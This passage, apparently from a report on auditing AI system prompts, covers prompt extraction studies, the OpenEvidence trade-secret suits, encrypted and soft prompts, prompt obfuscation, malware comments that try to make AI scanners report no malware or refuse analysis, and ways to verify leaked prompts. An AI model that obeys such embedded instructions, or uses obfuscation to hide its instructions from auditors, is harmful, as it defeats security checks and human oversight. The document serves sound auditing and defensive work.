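The method recovered most of the key terms from one prompt and almost none from another, although its similarity scores were about the same for all six agents. Li and colleagues attribute the poor result for SeeAct to its very wordy descriptions of tools, which a short recovered text mostly misses. Five older methods did much worse. They recovered no key terms in 24 of the 30 combinations of method and agent, yet those 24 still scored between 53 and 74 for similarity of meaning.

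### Whether a company can keep a prompt secret

Zheng and colleagues conclude that "prompt secrecy is not achievable with current technology." They tested two defences on four leading models whose prompts were known. A plain instruction not to reveal the prompt reduced the average similarity between the extracted and actual prompts only from 0.72 to 0.68. A detailed description of the extraction techniques reduced it to 0.59, and no model fell below 0.5.

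Even with a score of 0.5 or 0.6, little of the prompt may have been recovered. The two teams calculated similarity differently, so their numbers are not directly comparable, but Li and colleagues' failed attempts show that a text can miss every key term and still score in that range. When they added a plain defensive instruction of the same kind, similarity of meaning for their own method fell only from 81 to 73, but the share of key terms fell from 50% to 15%, which removed most of what an auditor would want to read. However, they had not adapted their method to get round the defence, as a determined attacker would.

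The claim in *Just Ask* is therefore reasonable if secrecy means that outsiders learn nothing. A company should assume that a persistent stranger can discover roughly what its assistant has been told to do, which may be enough for a competitor. The claim is too strong if it means that anyone can obtain the prompt's text. *Just Ask* also does not account for rules that a company moves out of the prompt and into ordinary code, which the model never receives and so cannot repeat, or establish how well a company could protect a prompt by making it unreadable.

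Li and colleagues' results matter more for investigating intent, because the evidence is often in a few words such as "only" and "twice". Extraction is least reliable for the long prompts of agents, the products that can do the most on a user's behalf. An extracted text is still a good reason to ask a company for the original, and the auditor can use it to decide what to ask about.

### Prompts as trade secrets

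OpenEvidence makes a chatbot that uses medical research to answer doctors' questions. In February 2025 it sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, in a federal court in Massachusetts. OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway's chief medical officer, Louis Mullie, had registered with the identification number of a health professional in Florida and repeatedly tried to make the chatbot reveal its system prompt. The claims included theft of trade secrets, computer fraud and breach of contract.

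OpenEvidence argued that a company writes its system prompt after studying the market, its users and its competitors, so much of the company's competitive advantage comes from the prompt. It accepted that companies may test each other's products, which it compared to a soft-drink maker buying and tasting a rival's drink. It likened extracting the prompt to sneaking into the rival's premises to get the recipe.

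Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) sets out the legal test for a trade secret. The owner must take reasonable measures to protect the information, and it must have economic value because other people do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. Pathway argued that OpenEvidence had described its prompt with metaphors such as "crown jewel" and had not shown it to the court even under seal. It added that some companies, including Anthropic, publish their prompts, so a prompt is not automatically a secret worth protecting.

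Pathway's other main argument was that it had taken nothing. OpenEvidence alleged dozens of attempts over many months, but Pathway said the case rested on a single 15-minute chat, in which the chatbot replied that such questions were outside its scope. Trade secret law covers acquiring, disclosing or using a secret, and Pathway said that trying to get one was not enough.

Both arguments are strong. The one about description forces any company in OpenEvidence's position to choose between explaining what is special about its prompt, at least to the judge and the other side's lawyers, and failing to prove that the prompt deserves protection. Suing to keep a prompt hidden can therefore let outsiders see it.

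The extraction studies would help a defendant argue that prompts are easy to find out. The dispute would then be about whether the defendant had obtained them by proper means. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, misrepresentation is improper, but reverse engineering (working out how a product is made by examining it) is not. The identification number could therefore have mattered more than anything Mullie typed into the chat. Pathway said he was a licensed Canadian doctor who had no American number and had otherwise registered under his real name.

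The court never decided any of this, because OpenEvidence dropped its case against Pathway in October 2025. Doximity, which OpenEvidence was also suing, had bought Pathway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence dropped the case without prejudice, which left it free to sue again, and planned to pursue the allegations in the Doximity case instead.

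OpenEvidence later gave up its trade-secret claim against Doximity, according to *醫療 AI 數據竊取疑雲落幕 OpenEvidence、Doximity 訴訟和解* (何, 2026). It kept its claims for computer fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment, and in January 2026 the judge allowed these and Doximity's counterclaims to go ahead. The two companies settled in October 2026, while they were still exchanging evidence, and asked the court to dismiss all claims and counterclaims permanently. *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that OpenEvidence had also settled a similar suit against a third company, Veracity Health. None of the three cases produced a judgment on whether a system prompt can be a trade secret.

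### Researchers acting in good faith

The Doximity case suggests that an outsider who extracts a prompt could face other claims even if the prompt is not a trade secret. Pathway disputed some of them, arguing that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, does not cover websites open to the public, and that breaking a site's terms of use does not by itself violate the Act. It also argued that terms a visitor never had to accept do not form a contract in Massachusetts. If courts agree, a researcher who uses a public chatbot without an account is much safer than one who registers with false details.

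American copyright law forbids people to circumvent technical locks on protected works. Pathway Medical quotes a 2024 recommendation from the US Copyright Office, which found that this ban "does not inhibit" research that tries to get past a model's safeguards through prompts. The finding helps researchers, but it does not affect claims based on contract, computer fraud or trade secrets.

The US Justice Department told federal prosecutors in 2022 not to bring computer-fraud charges over good-faith security research. That policy does not stop a company from suing. It also may not cover auditors, since an auditor investigating why a shop delays refunds, for example, is not looking for a security flaw.

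Written permission is the best protection, but the kettle shop can give it only for its own text. If the model's provider has added instructions that the shop has never seen, extraction may also reveal them, and the auditor would need the provider's permission too.

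## Prompts that are hidden, unreadable or written to mislead

The kettle template is easy to read partly because the shop didn't try to obscure it. The shop could have encrypted the text, had the program download it just before using it, or replaced the words with numbers that a model can use but a person can't read. Some malware authors instead leave readable text in a file to mislead whoever examines it.

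### Encrypted and downloaded prompts

A program must decrypt an encrypted prompt before an ordinary model service can use it, so the program needs the key. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes Skynet, a malware sample whose author encrypted most of its text. The 16-byte key was in the same file, so the researchers could decrypt the text too.

Encrypting a prompt would defeat a text search like SentinelLABS's. But an analyst who already had the program and suspected that it contained a prompt could still recover the prompt by running the program on an isolated computer and reading the decrypted text from memory.

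Malware authors have long hidden compiled code in a similar way, using packers that compress or encrypt a program and add a short routine to restore it in memory when it runs. But an analyst who captures the restored program has only processor instructions, whose purpose can be unclear, while a decrypted prompt contains the developer's own sentences. Encryption therefore protects a prompt less well than it protects code.

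Downloading the prompt at run time hides it better, because the file then contains at most a web address. The operators can also change the text, send different versions to different people, or withdraw it if they notice an analyst.

| Where the prompt is | Someone with only the file | Someone who runs the program and watches it | The company that runs the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the program, as plain text | Reads the template | Reads the filled prompt | Reads the filled prompt |
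| In the program, encrypted | Needs the key | Reads the filled prompt | Reads the filled prompt |
| Downloaded at run time | Sees an address at most | Reads that day's version | Reads every version it receives |
| On the developer's server | Sees nothing | Sees nothing | Reads the filled prompt |
| On the developer's server, along with the model | Sees nothing | Sees nothing | No outside company is involved |

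### What the model's provider can see

The company that runs the model is usually best placed to read a hidden prompt, because the program has to send it there in readable form. The company also receives any text the program used to fill gaps in the prompt. For example, the goal missing from PROMPTSPY's built-in prompt would have reached Google with the requests to Gemini.

Providers also have account records and can disable accounts, as Google did in the PROMPTFLUX case. In the SesameOp case, the account's history showed how little the operators had used OpenAI's models, which nobody could have learned from the program file.

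A provider sees a program's requests but not the program itself, so HONESTCUE's requests would have looked ordinary. The name on the account may be misleading too. LameHug used stolen keys, so its requests would have appeared in Hugging Face's records as the activity of unrelated customers. An attacker who divides the work among several companies' models leaves each company with only part of the evidence.

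Customers can also disguise their prompts from the provider. *DeepInvert* (2026) describes several methods meant to protect customers' privacy. The customer's computer turns the prompt into numbers, then scrambles them, mixes them together or adds random noise before sending them. The paper also describes attacks that recover the words. The simplest compares the disguised numbers with the publicly known numbers for each word, and the most sophisticated trains a second model to reverse the disguise. Disguising a prompt this way requires a service that accepts numbers, whereas ordinary commercial services expect text.

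A developer can avoid outside providers by downloading an open model and running it. Then no company has a record of the prompts or can refuse a request or close an account. If the model runs on the operator's own server, investigators have to seize the server or find it unprotected, as Google's analysts did with exploit_agent. The developer can also give the model input other than words.

### Soft prompts

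A language model looks up each token in a table to get a long list of numbers, then does arithmetic on those lists. Somebody who runs the model can skip the table and put in other lists. A soft prompt is a series of such lists, which a training procedure adjusts little by little until the model does a task well. Nobody writes a soft prompt, and its numbers need not match those of any word.

Developers mostly use soft prompts to improve performance, not for secrecy. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill, 2026) cites research in which soft prompts matched or outperformed retraining the model, with far fewer numbers to adjust.

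The obvious way to read a soft prompt is to replace each list of numbers with the word whose own list is closest. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, call the result "inscrutable gibberish". An early experiment showed that the same method can also mislead readers by producing a clear sentence unrelated to what the soft prompt does.

For that experiment, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, trained soft prompts for five sorting tasks, such as labelling news articles by topic. They used GPT-2, a model that was small even then. They also chose 62 irrelevant texts, and trained each soft prompt to stay close to one of them while it learned its task. The training procedure minimised this sum:

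```
error on the task + γ × distance from the chosen text
```

The number γ sets how much the distance matters. With γ at 0.01, the closest words overlapped with the chosen text by 94% on average, and accuracy was less than 2% lower than with an unrestricted soft prompt of the same length. The closest words to one prompt for sorting news were, word for word, an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. For a prompt that rated film reviews, they were a line of computer code.

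This is possible because each word is the closest one to every point in a region. Training can move a list around within that region, which changes the model's output but not the word an analyst reads. Accuracy fell by 1.2% in the smallest model tested and by 0.2% in the largest, so the problem seemed to get worse with model size. Soft prompts whose closest words described the right task were no more accurate than the others.

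Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking job applicants. The prompt discriminates against a minority, but the company reassures its customers by showing them a harmless text made of the words closest to the prompt's numbers. The kettle shop could likewise use a soft prompt whose closest words promised everyone an immediate refund, and those words would not be evidence of how the assistant treats Ruth.

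Newer methods use a language model to interpret the numbers. In *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024) inserted the model's internal representation of a soft prompt into a request to describe the task. The descriptions were often accurate for the five tasks they tried. Kongsomjit and colleagues found that this method often produced nonsense on a wider range of tasks. They instead trained a translator on pairs of soft prompts and written task descriptions.

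When tested as ordinary prompts, the translations on average scored 32% as well as the soft prompts they came from, against 13% for the older method. Correct descriptions of the tasks did only somewhat better than the translations. Much of the gap between the translations and the soft prompts is therefore probably because a trained soft prompt does these tasks far better than any plain description, not because the translator got the task wrong.

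A translation of a soft prompt could be fluent even when it got the task wrong. One soft prompt for rating film reviews came out as an instruction to sort messages into invitations, requests to share a post, and information. An analyst can catch such an error by running the translation as a prompt and comparing its results with the soft prompt's.

Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge that the translator has a more basic limit. It learned to describe what a task is, but not how the model should do it. Given a soft prompt from the kettle shop, it might correctly report that the assistant handles returns but leave out that customers must ask twice.

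### Garbled strings and prompt obfuscation

A prompt can also be unreadable even when it consists of ordinary characters. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) collected 100 replies to each ordinary prompt they tested, then had a program search for other strings that made the same replies as likely as possible. For "Describe the star formation process." the search produced "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect".

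They measured how closely a substitute matched the original with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of this difference over replies to the original prompt:

```
log P(reply | original) − log P(reply | substitute)
```

A value of zero would mean that the two prompts produced each reply with the same probability. The garbled string scored 4.4. GPT-4's guess at the original prompt, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", scored 16.3, although a human reader would think it much closer to the original than the garbled string.

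The garbled prompts often worked on models they weren't designed for. Of 100 prompts made with the open model Vicuna, 75 drew top-rated replies from Gemini Pro, 62 from GPT-4 and 36 from Claude 3 Haiku. All of these models are now obsolete. An analyst would notice such a string immediately and may find a telling word like "stars" in it, but could easily miss a condition such as "only if the customer asks twice".

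Pape, Mavali and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models*, set out to hide system prompts. Their method starts from a random prompt and adjusts it until the model's replies to 640 sample inputs resemble those it gives with the original. When they first tried this with text, the disguised version of "Reply with a pirate accent." contained the words "Speak pirate tone". Making the text less readable also made the replies less like those given with the original prompt. They had more success with soft prompts.

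In one test on Llama 3.1, an open model, replies under the disguised soft prompt scored 0.82 for similarity in meaning to replies under the original prompt. Two sets of replies under the original scored 0.80 with each other, and replies without the hidden instructions scored 0.73. By these figures, the soft prompt worked as well as the original. The figures may slightly overstate its performance, because the researchers took the best value that each measure reached during the process.

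Prompt obfuscation hides a rule's wording but not its effects. The team's 105 extraction queries recovered the exact text of the ordinary pirate prompt about 15 times per data set, but never recovered the disguised one. The assistant still answered at least one of those queries in pirate talk, so an observer could easily guess the instruction.

Someone with the model and the soft prompt's numbers could read off the closest words, but this worked no better than guessing at random. A more elaborate search recovered fragments such as "pirate accent" among a lot of nonsense. Pape and colleagues consider this level of access very unrealistic for a thief. A regulator might be able to demand it, but would do better to demand the readable prompt the company needed to start the process. But a soft prompt trained directly on examples may never have had a readable version.

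Later tests were less favourable to the method. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, tried it with 50 prompts typical of real applications. They had a language model score leakage and usefulness from 1 to 10:

| Defence, on two Llama models | Leakage (lower is better) | Usefulness of replies (higher is better) |
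|---|---|---|
| Protective changes to the prompt's wording | 5.4 to 7.1 | 7.1 to 7.6 |
| Prompt obfuscation | 1.1 | 4.3 to 5.3 |

Yang and colleagues were promoting their own defence, but their explanation for the lost usefulness is convincing. The disguised prompt is fitted only to the sample inputs, which can't cover everything a complicated prompt is for. Most of the prompts in the 2024 study combined a simple task with a style of speaking, which shows in almost every reply. The kettle template's rule about injuries matters only when a customer mentions one. If no sample message did, the disguised prompt could lose the rule, and an auditor who had read the original would wrongly expect injured customers to reach a member of staff.

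Their own defence keeps the system prompt as readable text and adds a short soft prompt after an instruction to keep it secret. In their tests, it prevented leaks about as well and produced more useful replies. It is also better for auditors, because the company can still hand over the sentences that the model receives.

### Messages to AI scanners

Security companies increasingly use language models to examine suspicious files, and some malware authors now write messages to those models. JFrog's *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* explains why this might work. The model receives the scanner's instructions and the suspicious file as one run of text and cannot reliably identify where the instructions end.

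One of these messages, in Skynet, told the model to forget its instructions, act as a calculator and reply that it had detected no malware. Check Point Research tried the message on two OpenAI models in 2025, and neither followed it.

In June 2026 the developers of some spyware tried to make AI models refuse to analyze it. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an analysis of a file that began with fake system instructions and text about nuclear and biological weapons. The text was in a comment, a part of a program that the computer skips, so it didn't affect how the spyware ran. According to Tom's Hardware, the developers used the comment to tell the scanning model that it had no safety guidelines and to ask it to create such weapons. A model that refused might stop before it reached the malicious code further down.

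The same month, Mascellino's *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage* (2026) reported that SentinelLABS had found a North Korea-linked program that also targeted AI scanners. ESET's *GuardBreaker*, from September 2026, describes a script that contained a request for help with a nuclear weapon, which a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine. It also mentions a software package that repeated "You're absolutely right!" tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the scanning model's context window.

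None of this affects older methods of analysis, which don't follow instructions written in a file. They compare the file's contents with known malware, measure how random the data looks, decode the hidden parts or watch what the program does when it runs. A person would also notice the short line in the JavaScript file that unpacks an enormous block of scrambled text and runs it.

The messages sometimes fool a model. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, examined 84 samples from four malware families for Cisco's research group Talos. The best techniques turned the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. That is a serious failure rate for a scanner that depends on a model alone. Fetterman recommends keeping the models but building scanners to treat text in a sample as evidence, never as an instruction.

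Unlike packed code, these messages must be in plain text for the scanning model to read them, so an analyst can search for them. Talos does this and uses what it finds to identify more malware.

### Concealment as evidence

A message to a scanner can show what its author wanted. The earliest family in the Talos study, FRUITSHELL, lets an attacker control a computer remotely. Its author put a comment at the top of the script telling AI systems that it only generates prime numbers, though it contains no code that does so. It is hard to think of an innocent reason to write that. ESET takes the nuclear-weapon comment as a sign that the attackers expected an AI scanner among the target's defences. That is plausible, since the group's malware had checked for well-known analysis tools in other attacks.

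Even so, the person who used the message may not have written it. Fetterman found the FRUITSHELL comment copied verbatim into nine other scripts from at least four sources. A wish to avoid detection also does not establish what the author was hiding. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes a script with thousands of lines of notices assuring AI reviewers that the code was legitimate. It was among scripts that people used to route internet traffic through Cloudflare's service. Some people use such tools for crime and others to get around state censorship, and both have a reason to fool a reviewer.

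Hiding a prompt is much weaker evidence of bad intent, because honest developers often do it. Yang and colleagues tested 1,200 applications, most of which leaked their prompts. About 52% of the developers whose prompts leaked had included instructions to keep them secret. Some of those prompts contained private documents or the developer's home address. One, for a popular travel planner, contained the key to a mapping service. These developers would have been wiser to leave such information out, but they had good reason to hide prompts that contained it.

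Pape and colleagues recognise that a developer could use their method to hide fraud or manipulation, and they urge developers to tell auditors about its use when appropriate. A company worried only about competitors can tell an auditor and share the original prompt in confidence. It would also want to keep the original because its developers can't easily edit a list of numbers when the refund policy changes. If a company claimed to have deleted the only readable copy, an auditor would have good reason to ask how its staff maintain the product.

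## Checking that a prompt is genuine, complete and in use

Suppose the kettle shop publishes its returns prompt, and a former employee sends an auditor a longer copy that contains something damaging. The auditor has to find out whether the longer copy is authentic, whether it is complete, whether the assistant ever ran on it, and whether it was in use on the day Ruth asked for her money. The copy could pass some of these checks and fail others, for example if it is a genuine draft that the shop never used.

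### Measuring how much two copies share

The auditor can start by comparing the two versions. Take one invented sentence from each:

```
Published: Offer a replacement before you offer a refund.
Leaked:    Offer a replacement before you offer a refund
           and never mention the legal deadline.
```

Researchers usually cut each text into overlapping sequences of words, often five words long, and count how many the texts share. The published sentence has eight words and therefore four such sequences, from "offer a replacement before you" to "before you offer a refund". The leaked sentence has fourteen words and ten sequences, which include all four from the published one. Two common measures use these counts:

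```
containment of A in B = sequences in both ÷ sequences in A
Jaccard similarity    = sequences in both ÷ sequences in either
```

The containment of the published sentence in the leaked one is 4 ÷ 4, or 100%. Their Jaccard similarity is 4 ÷ 10, or 40%, because extra text in either version lowers it. Jaccard similarity is therefore good for finding near-identical files, and containment for finding a short text inside a long one.

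The perfect containment score shows that whoever produced the leaked sentence had the published sentence or the text it came from. But anyone can read the published sentence, and a forger would naturally start from it. The score is no evidence that the last six words, the only damaging ones, are genuine.

A high containment score can also hide a small change. If the leaked sentence had "after" instead of "before", its score would fall to zero, because all four published sequences include "before". In a 3,000-word prompt, the same change would affect at most five sequences, so containment would stay above 99.8%. An auditor who cares about particular words has to read the differences as well as the score.

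### A collection of mostly unverified prompts

Most leaked prompts have no official version to compare them with. Patsakis and colleagues merged four public collections into a set of 407 prompts from 62 vendors. Only 31 were official publications, all from Anthropic. The researchers could not verify the accuracy, completeness or dates of the other 376.

The collections overlapped, so the researchers compared the prompts within each vendor and grouped those with a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.85. They kept prompts separate if their filenames had different model names or versions, because Anthropic's prompts for two models on the same day could score 0.97. This produced 29 groups of duplicates, covering 66 files, and left about 370 distinct prompts.

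They kept the duplicates because they considered agreement between collections to be evidence of an accurate copy. That is true if the collectors worked independently, but one may have copied another. A model that can search the web may also find somebody else's leaked copy and repeat it. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison raised the possibility that a text a user had obtained from Grok 4 Heavy was the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, which the model had found online. In any case, 341 of the 407 files had no duplicate in another collection.

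Companies' prompts can share text, so finding much of a leaked prompt in another company's product doesn't alone show that the leak is fake. About half of the five-word sequences in a prompt for Tencent's coding agent also appear in the prompt for Cline, another coding agent. The sentence that tells each model what it is differs only in the product's name.

Patsakis and colleagues also used a program to sort each paragraph of the prompts by topic, based on its vocabulary. The program assigned 58.0% of the words to tools and procedures, 12.4% to formatting and 5.4% to safety. The researchers concluded that leaked prompts are more like configuration files than statements of values.

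In a check of 48 paragraphs, six from each category, the program had put only 73% in the right category. It was right about only four of the six paragraphs for tools, and the same number for safety. Software, rather than independent human readers, also did the checking. The main finding could still hold despite errors of this size. If a third of the words assigned to tools were really about safety, tools would still account for about 39% of the total and safety for about 25%.

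Patsakis and colleagues recognise that the number of words devoted to a subject is a poor guide to its importance. The kettle shop's rule about injuries takes up only two lines but overrides everything else. The researchers also counted lines with emphatic words such as "NEVER" or "CRITICAL", which are a better sign of what a developer worried about. Of 4,725 such lines, 639 concerned tool use and 56 safety or harmful content. But a developer may capitalise a rule because the model kept breaking it, rather than because breaking it would do great harm.

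### What the published Claude prompts leave out

Anthropic's publications allowed a direct test of completeness. Patsakis and colleagues matched five of its published prompts with leaked prompts for the same Claude models:

| Model | Published words | Leaked words | Containment of published text in leaked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 2,819 | 14,190 | 86% |
| Opus 4.7 | 3,678 | 21,177 | 76% |
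| Opus 4.8 | 3,344 | 24,784 | 94% |
| Fable 5 | 2,677 | 17,501 | 88% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2,882 | 23,425 | 38% |

The published prompts average 3,080 words, of which 34.5% are about safety and 17.1% about tools. The leaked ones average 20,215 words, of which 8.9% are about safety and 57.2% about tools. A reader would conclude from the published version alone that Anthropic uses the prompt mainly to make Claude behave responsibly, and from the leaked version alone that it is mainly a manual for operating tools.

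The leaked prompts contain roughly 1,800 words about safety on average, against roughly 1,100 in the published ones. Safety makes up a smaller share of the leaked prompts because they contain so much other material. The figures therefore don't support the conclusion that Anthropic shows the public more concern for safety than it shows the model.

In four of the five pairs, containment is high enough to show that the leaked file includes most of the text Anthropic published, but this doesn't authenticate the rest of the file. Even for Opus 4.8, which has the highest containment, the published text can account for only about an eighth of the leaked file.

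Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, points out that Anthropic's published prompts omit the descriptions of Claude's tools. A leaked copy of the Claude 4 prompt began with the published material and continued with tool instructions, including 6,471 tokens about web search alone. A model with a search tool needs some instructions for it, so a complete prompt should be longer than the published one. This gives some reason to believe that the extra text in the leaked copy is real, but it can't confirm any particular sentence.

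Some of those sentences matter a great deal for judging intent. One is an instruction to Claude never to apologise for or admit to copyright infringement, even if a user accuses it. Nothing in the published version would lead a reader to expect this. The stated reason is that Claude is not a lawyer. If a quotation left out that reason, the instruction would look like an order to deny wrongdoing, when it could equally be meant to stop a chatbot from giving legal opinions. An audit of how prompts treat users, such as that of Lin and colleagues, could therefore reach different conclusions depending on whether it used the published prompt, the leaked prompt or a quotation from either.

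Sonnet 4.6 is the exception, with containment of 38%. The documentation for garak, a tool for testing language models, describes a similar measure based on sequences of characters. On that scale, about 0.85 means small differences in wording, and about 0.5 means some shared phrases among a lot of unrelated text. The leaked Sonnet file may come from a different date or product, or it may be a poor copy. An auditor can't tell which from the score, and so should not treat the file as a fuller version of the published prompt.

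### Genuine text that the product may not use

A program can contain a genuine prompt that it never sends to a model. Willison's *Leaked Windsurf prompt* describes a prompt found in 2025 in the installed files of Windsurf, Codeium's code editor. The prompt described the model as a programmer who "desperately needs money for your mother's cancer treatment". It also stated that the model's predecessor had been killed for not checking its work, and that Codeium would pay a billion dollars for a job done well.

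Willison found the text in his own copy of the app, so there was little doubt that it came from Codeium. But a Windsurf engineer, Andy Zhang, replied that it was "purely for r&d" and that no production feature used it.

Zhang's explanation is plausible, since developers often leave old experiments in their software, but it comes from the company itself. An analyst could check it by looking for code that uses the text and by recording what the app sends while it runs. Finding the prompt in a request would disprove the explanation, but failing to find it would only weakly support it, because the app might use the prompt only for some customers or settings, or a server might add it after the request leaves the app. The text shows that somebody at the company considered this way of motivating a model, but not that any customer's request ever included it.

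Conversely, a product can run on text that is missing from the official copy. In July 2025, after Grok had produced antisemitic replies, xAI blamed a line in the system prompt that told the chatbot not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Willison noted that this line appeared nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts, which the company updated by hand. An auditor who relied on those prompts would have had authentic text that lacked the instruction xAI blamed.

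The auditor also has to know which product a prompt belongs to. Anthropic's published prompts apply to its web and mobile apps, not to Claude when other developers use it in their own software. The kettle shop could run one prompt on its website and another in its app, or test two refund rules on different customers in the same week.

### Testing which prompt a service runs

An outsider can look for evidence of the active prompt in a service's replies. In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) used a statistical test that Levin and colleagues had designed for companies that suspect someone else is using their prompt. An auditor could apply the same test to the kettle shop.

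The auditor asks the shop's assistant some questions about returns, repeating each one several times, then asks the same model with the leaked prompt the same questions the same number of times. Another model turns each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers used to compare meanings. The auditor averages the embeddings from each source and calculates the cosine similarity between the two averages.

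Two sets of replies generated with the same prompt will differ somewhat, so the auditor needs to know how much difference to expect by chance. A program estimates this by repeatedly mixing the two sets of replies to each question, dividing them again at random and recalculating the similarity. If 12 of 1,000 random divisions give a similarity as low as the original, the p-value is 0.012. Kröger and Barkett treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence that the prompts are different.

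They tried this on pairs of prompts, most of which differed because one had an added religious or political slant. About a quarter of the pairs were identical, to show how often the test raised a false alarm:

| Experiment | Different prompts detected | False alarms with identical prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Religious slant, three models | 222 of 231 | 3 of 69 |
| Sympathy for a conspiracy theory, three models | 185 of 186 | 2 of 114 |
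| Grok 4's published prompt, with and without a conservative Christian slant | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

These error rates are low, but the first two experiments used very short prompts, and the third tested only one altered version of a realistic prompt. An auditor who ran the test every day at a threshold of 0.05 would get about 18 false alarms a year, even if the prompt never changed.

The test works better for ruling a prompt out than for confirming it. When it finds no significant difference, its official result is "Insufficient evidence", not a match. If none of the auditor's questions mentions an injury, prompts with and without the shop's injury rule might produce the same replies.

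A significant difference is also hard to interpret. Kröger and Barkett report that even typing errors in a system prompt can produce one, so the test could reject a leaked copy that had no important errors. The company might also have changed something other than the prompt. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists further training and compression of the model as possible changes, along with a new system prompt.

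Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, show that tests of whether a service runs the model it advertises can mistake a system prompt for a different model. When they added a system prompt to a service that did run the advertised model, two existing tests that compare replies wrongly reported a different model in 67% and 53% of cases. Their own test offers the model several equivalent tools, such as calendars from different companies, and records which one it picks. It was wrong in 7% of cases.

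An auditor could use both kinds of test. If the choice of tools matches the expected model but the replies don't match the expected prompt, a different prompt is the more likely explanation. This is only moderate evidence, because Wang and colleagues tried added system prompts on just five models.

### Having the hardware certify the prompt

A company could instead use remote attestation to prove which prompt it uses. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents even the computer's operator can't read or alter. When software starts there, the processor calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the software changes, and signs it with a key that others can trace to the manufacturer. An auditor who knows the right hash can compare it with the signed one from anywhere.

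Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes attestation for public agencies that use a model to help assess grant applications. The agency would keep a signed record of the application, the model, the scoring rules, the prompt template and the result. An auditor could then check that the agency had used the template it declared. Applicants could not read the template, so they could not tailor their applications to it. Bicakci adds that attestation would not show that the assessment was fair.

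Attestation can help verify a prompt only if the signed record covers it. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a scheme whose signed hash includes the system prompt, the inputs and the output. Other schemes cover less. *AEX* (2026) proposes signed receipts for requests to a model, but explicitly does not claim to prove that no hidden prompt exists.

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system that proves an agent's replies passed through a particular safety check. It detected every attempt to tamper with the check, the signed statement or the reply. Replies took 34% longer on average, and the server cost about 18 times as much per hour as a basic one. But the developer's prompt stays private, and the system loads it only after the processor has calculated the hash, so the hash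 does not cover it. The proof would still be valid if the prompt told the agent to mislead its users in ways that the check missed.

All these schemes require trust in whoever makes or runs the hardware. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) relies on mathematical proofs instead. The company publishes a commitment, a short code computed from its model and hidden prompts. With each answer it can include a proof, which anyone can check against the commitment without learning what the prompts contain. Checking a proof takes about a hundredth of a second, but producing one took 450 seconds on a graphics processor, even for a very small model, so the system is still a research prototype.

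The public can't learn what a prompt is for from a proof that keeps the prompt secret. Such a proof would still help an auditor who receives the text in confidence. The auditor could hash the text and compare the result with the signed hash. A match would show that the company had handed over the right text, with no sentences missing from the part the hash covers.

### Establishing the date

Ruth's complaint depends on the prompt that was active when she wrote. If the shop added its refund rule a week later, the rule can't explain what happened to her.

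Collections of leaked prompts often contain several versions for one product, but these may not be a reliable record of what the company changed. Patsakis and colleagues tested this by counting the words added and removed between consecutive versions. In Anthropic's published prompts for its Sonnet models, an average of 1,319 words changed from one version to the next. In a leaked series of Claude prompts over a similar period, the average was 15,049.

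The comparison is not quite fair, because the published prompts omit the tool instructions, which may really change faster than the rest. But leaked copies can also differ because of how people obtained them. One person may capture a prompt with web search on and another with it off, or someone may get only the first half. In the leaked series, the Opus 4.7 prompt has 16,946 words added and 9,959 removed compared with the Opus 4.6 prompt. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how many of those changes Anthropic made, so an investigator who presented the removed words as instructions the company had deleted could be badly wrong.

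Official archives are better. Anthropic's goes back to July 2024. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, used a coding agent to turn it into a version history in Git, the tool most programmers use to track changes. He had the agent give each version a made-up Git date that matched its publication date. He was open about this, but anyone who creates a Git history can choose its dates. Even an accurate date in the kettle shop's own history would show when somebody saved the new wording, not when customers began to receive it. The auditor also needs the record of when the shop put each version into service.

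Outsiders can sometimes narrow down when a system changed. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) recommends using archived web pages to establish what a company declared at launch, because later pages may describe a different configuration. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 model services over more than four months. The researchers compared each model's probabilities for a single token from one day to the next and found 37 suspected changes. They asked two of the providers about the changes suspected in their services, and both declined to give details. A record like this could show that something changed around the time of Ruth's complaint, but not whether it was the prompt.

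The best evidence would be a log of the request that carried Ruth's own message. It would contain the time and the prompt exactly as the shop's server sent it, with its gaps filled. The shop and the company that runs the model may each have kept such a log. If both did, the auditor can compare them.

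## Reading purpose from the wording

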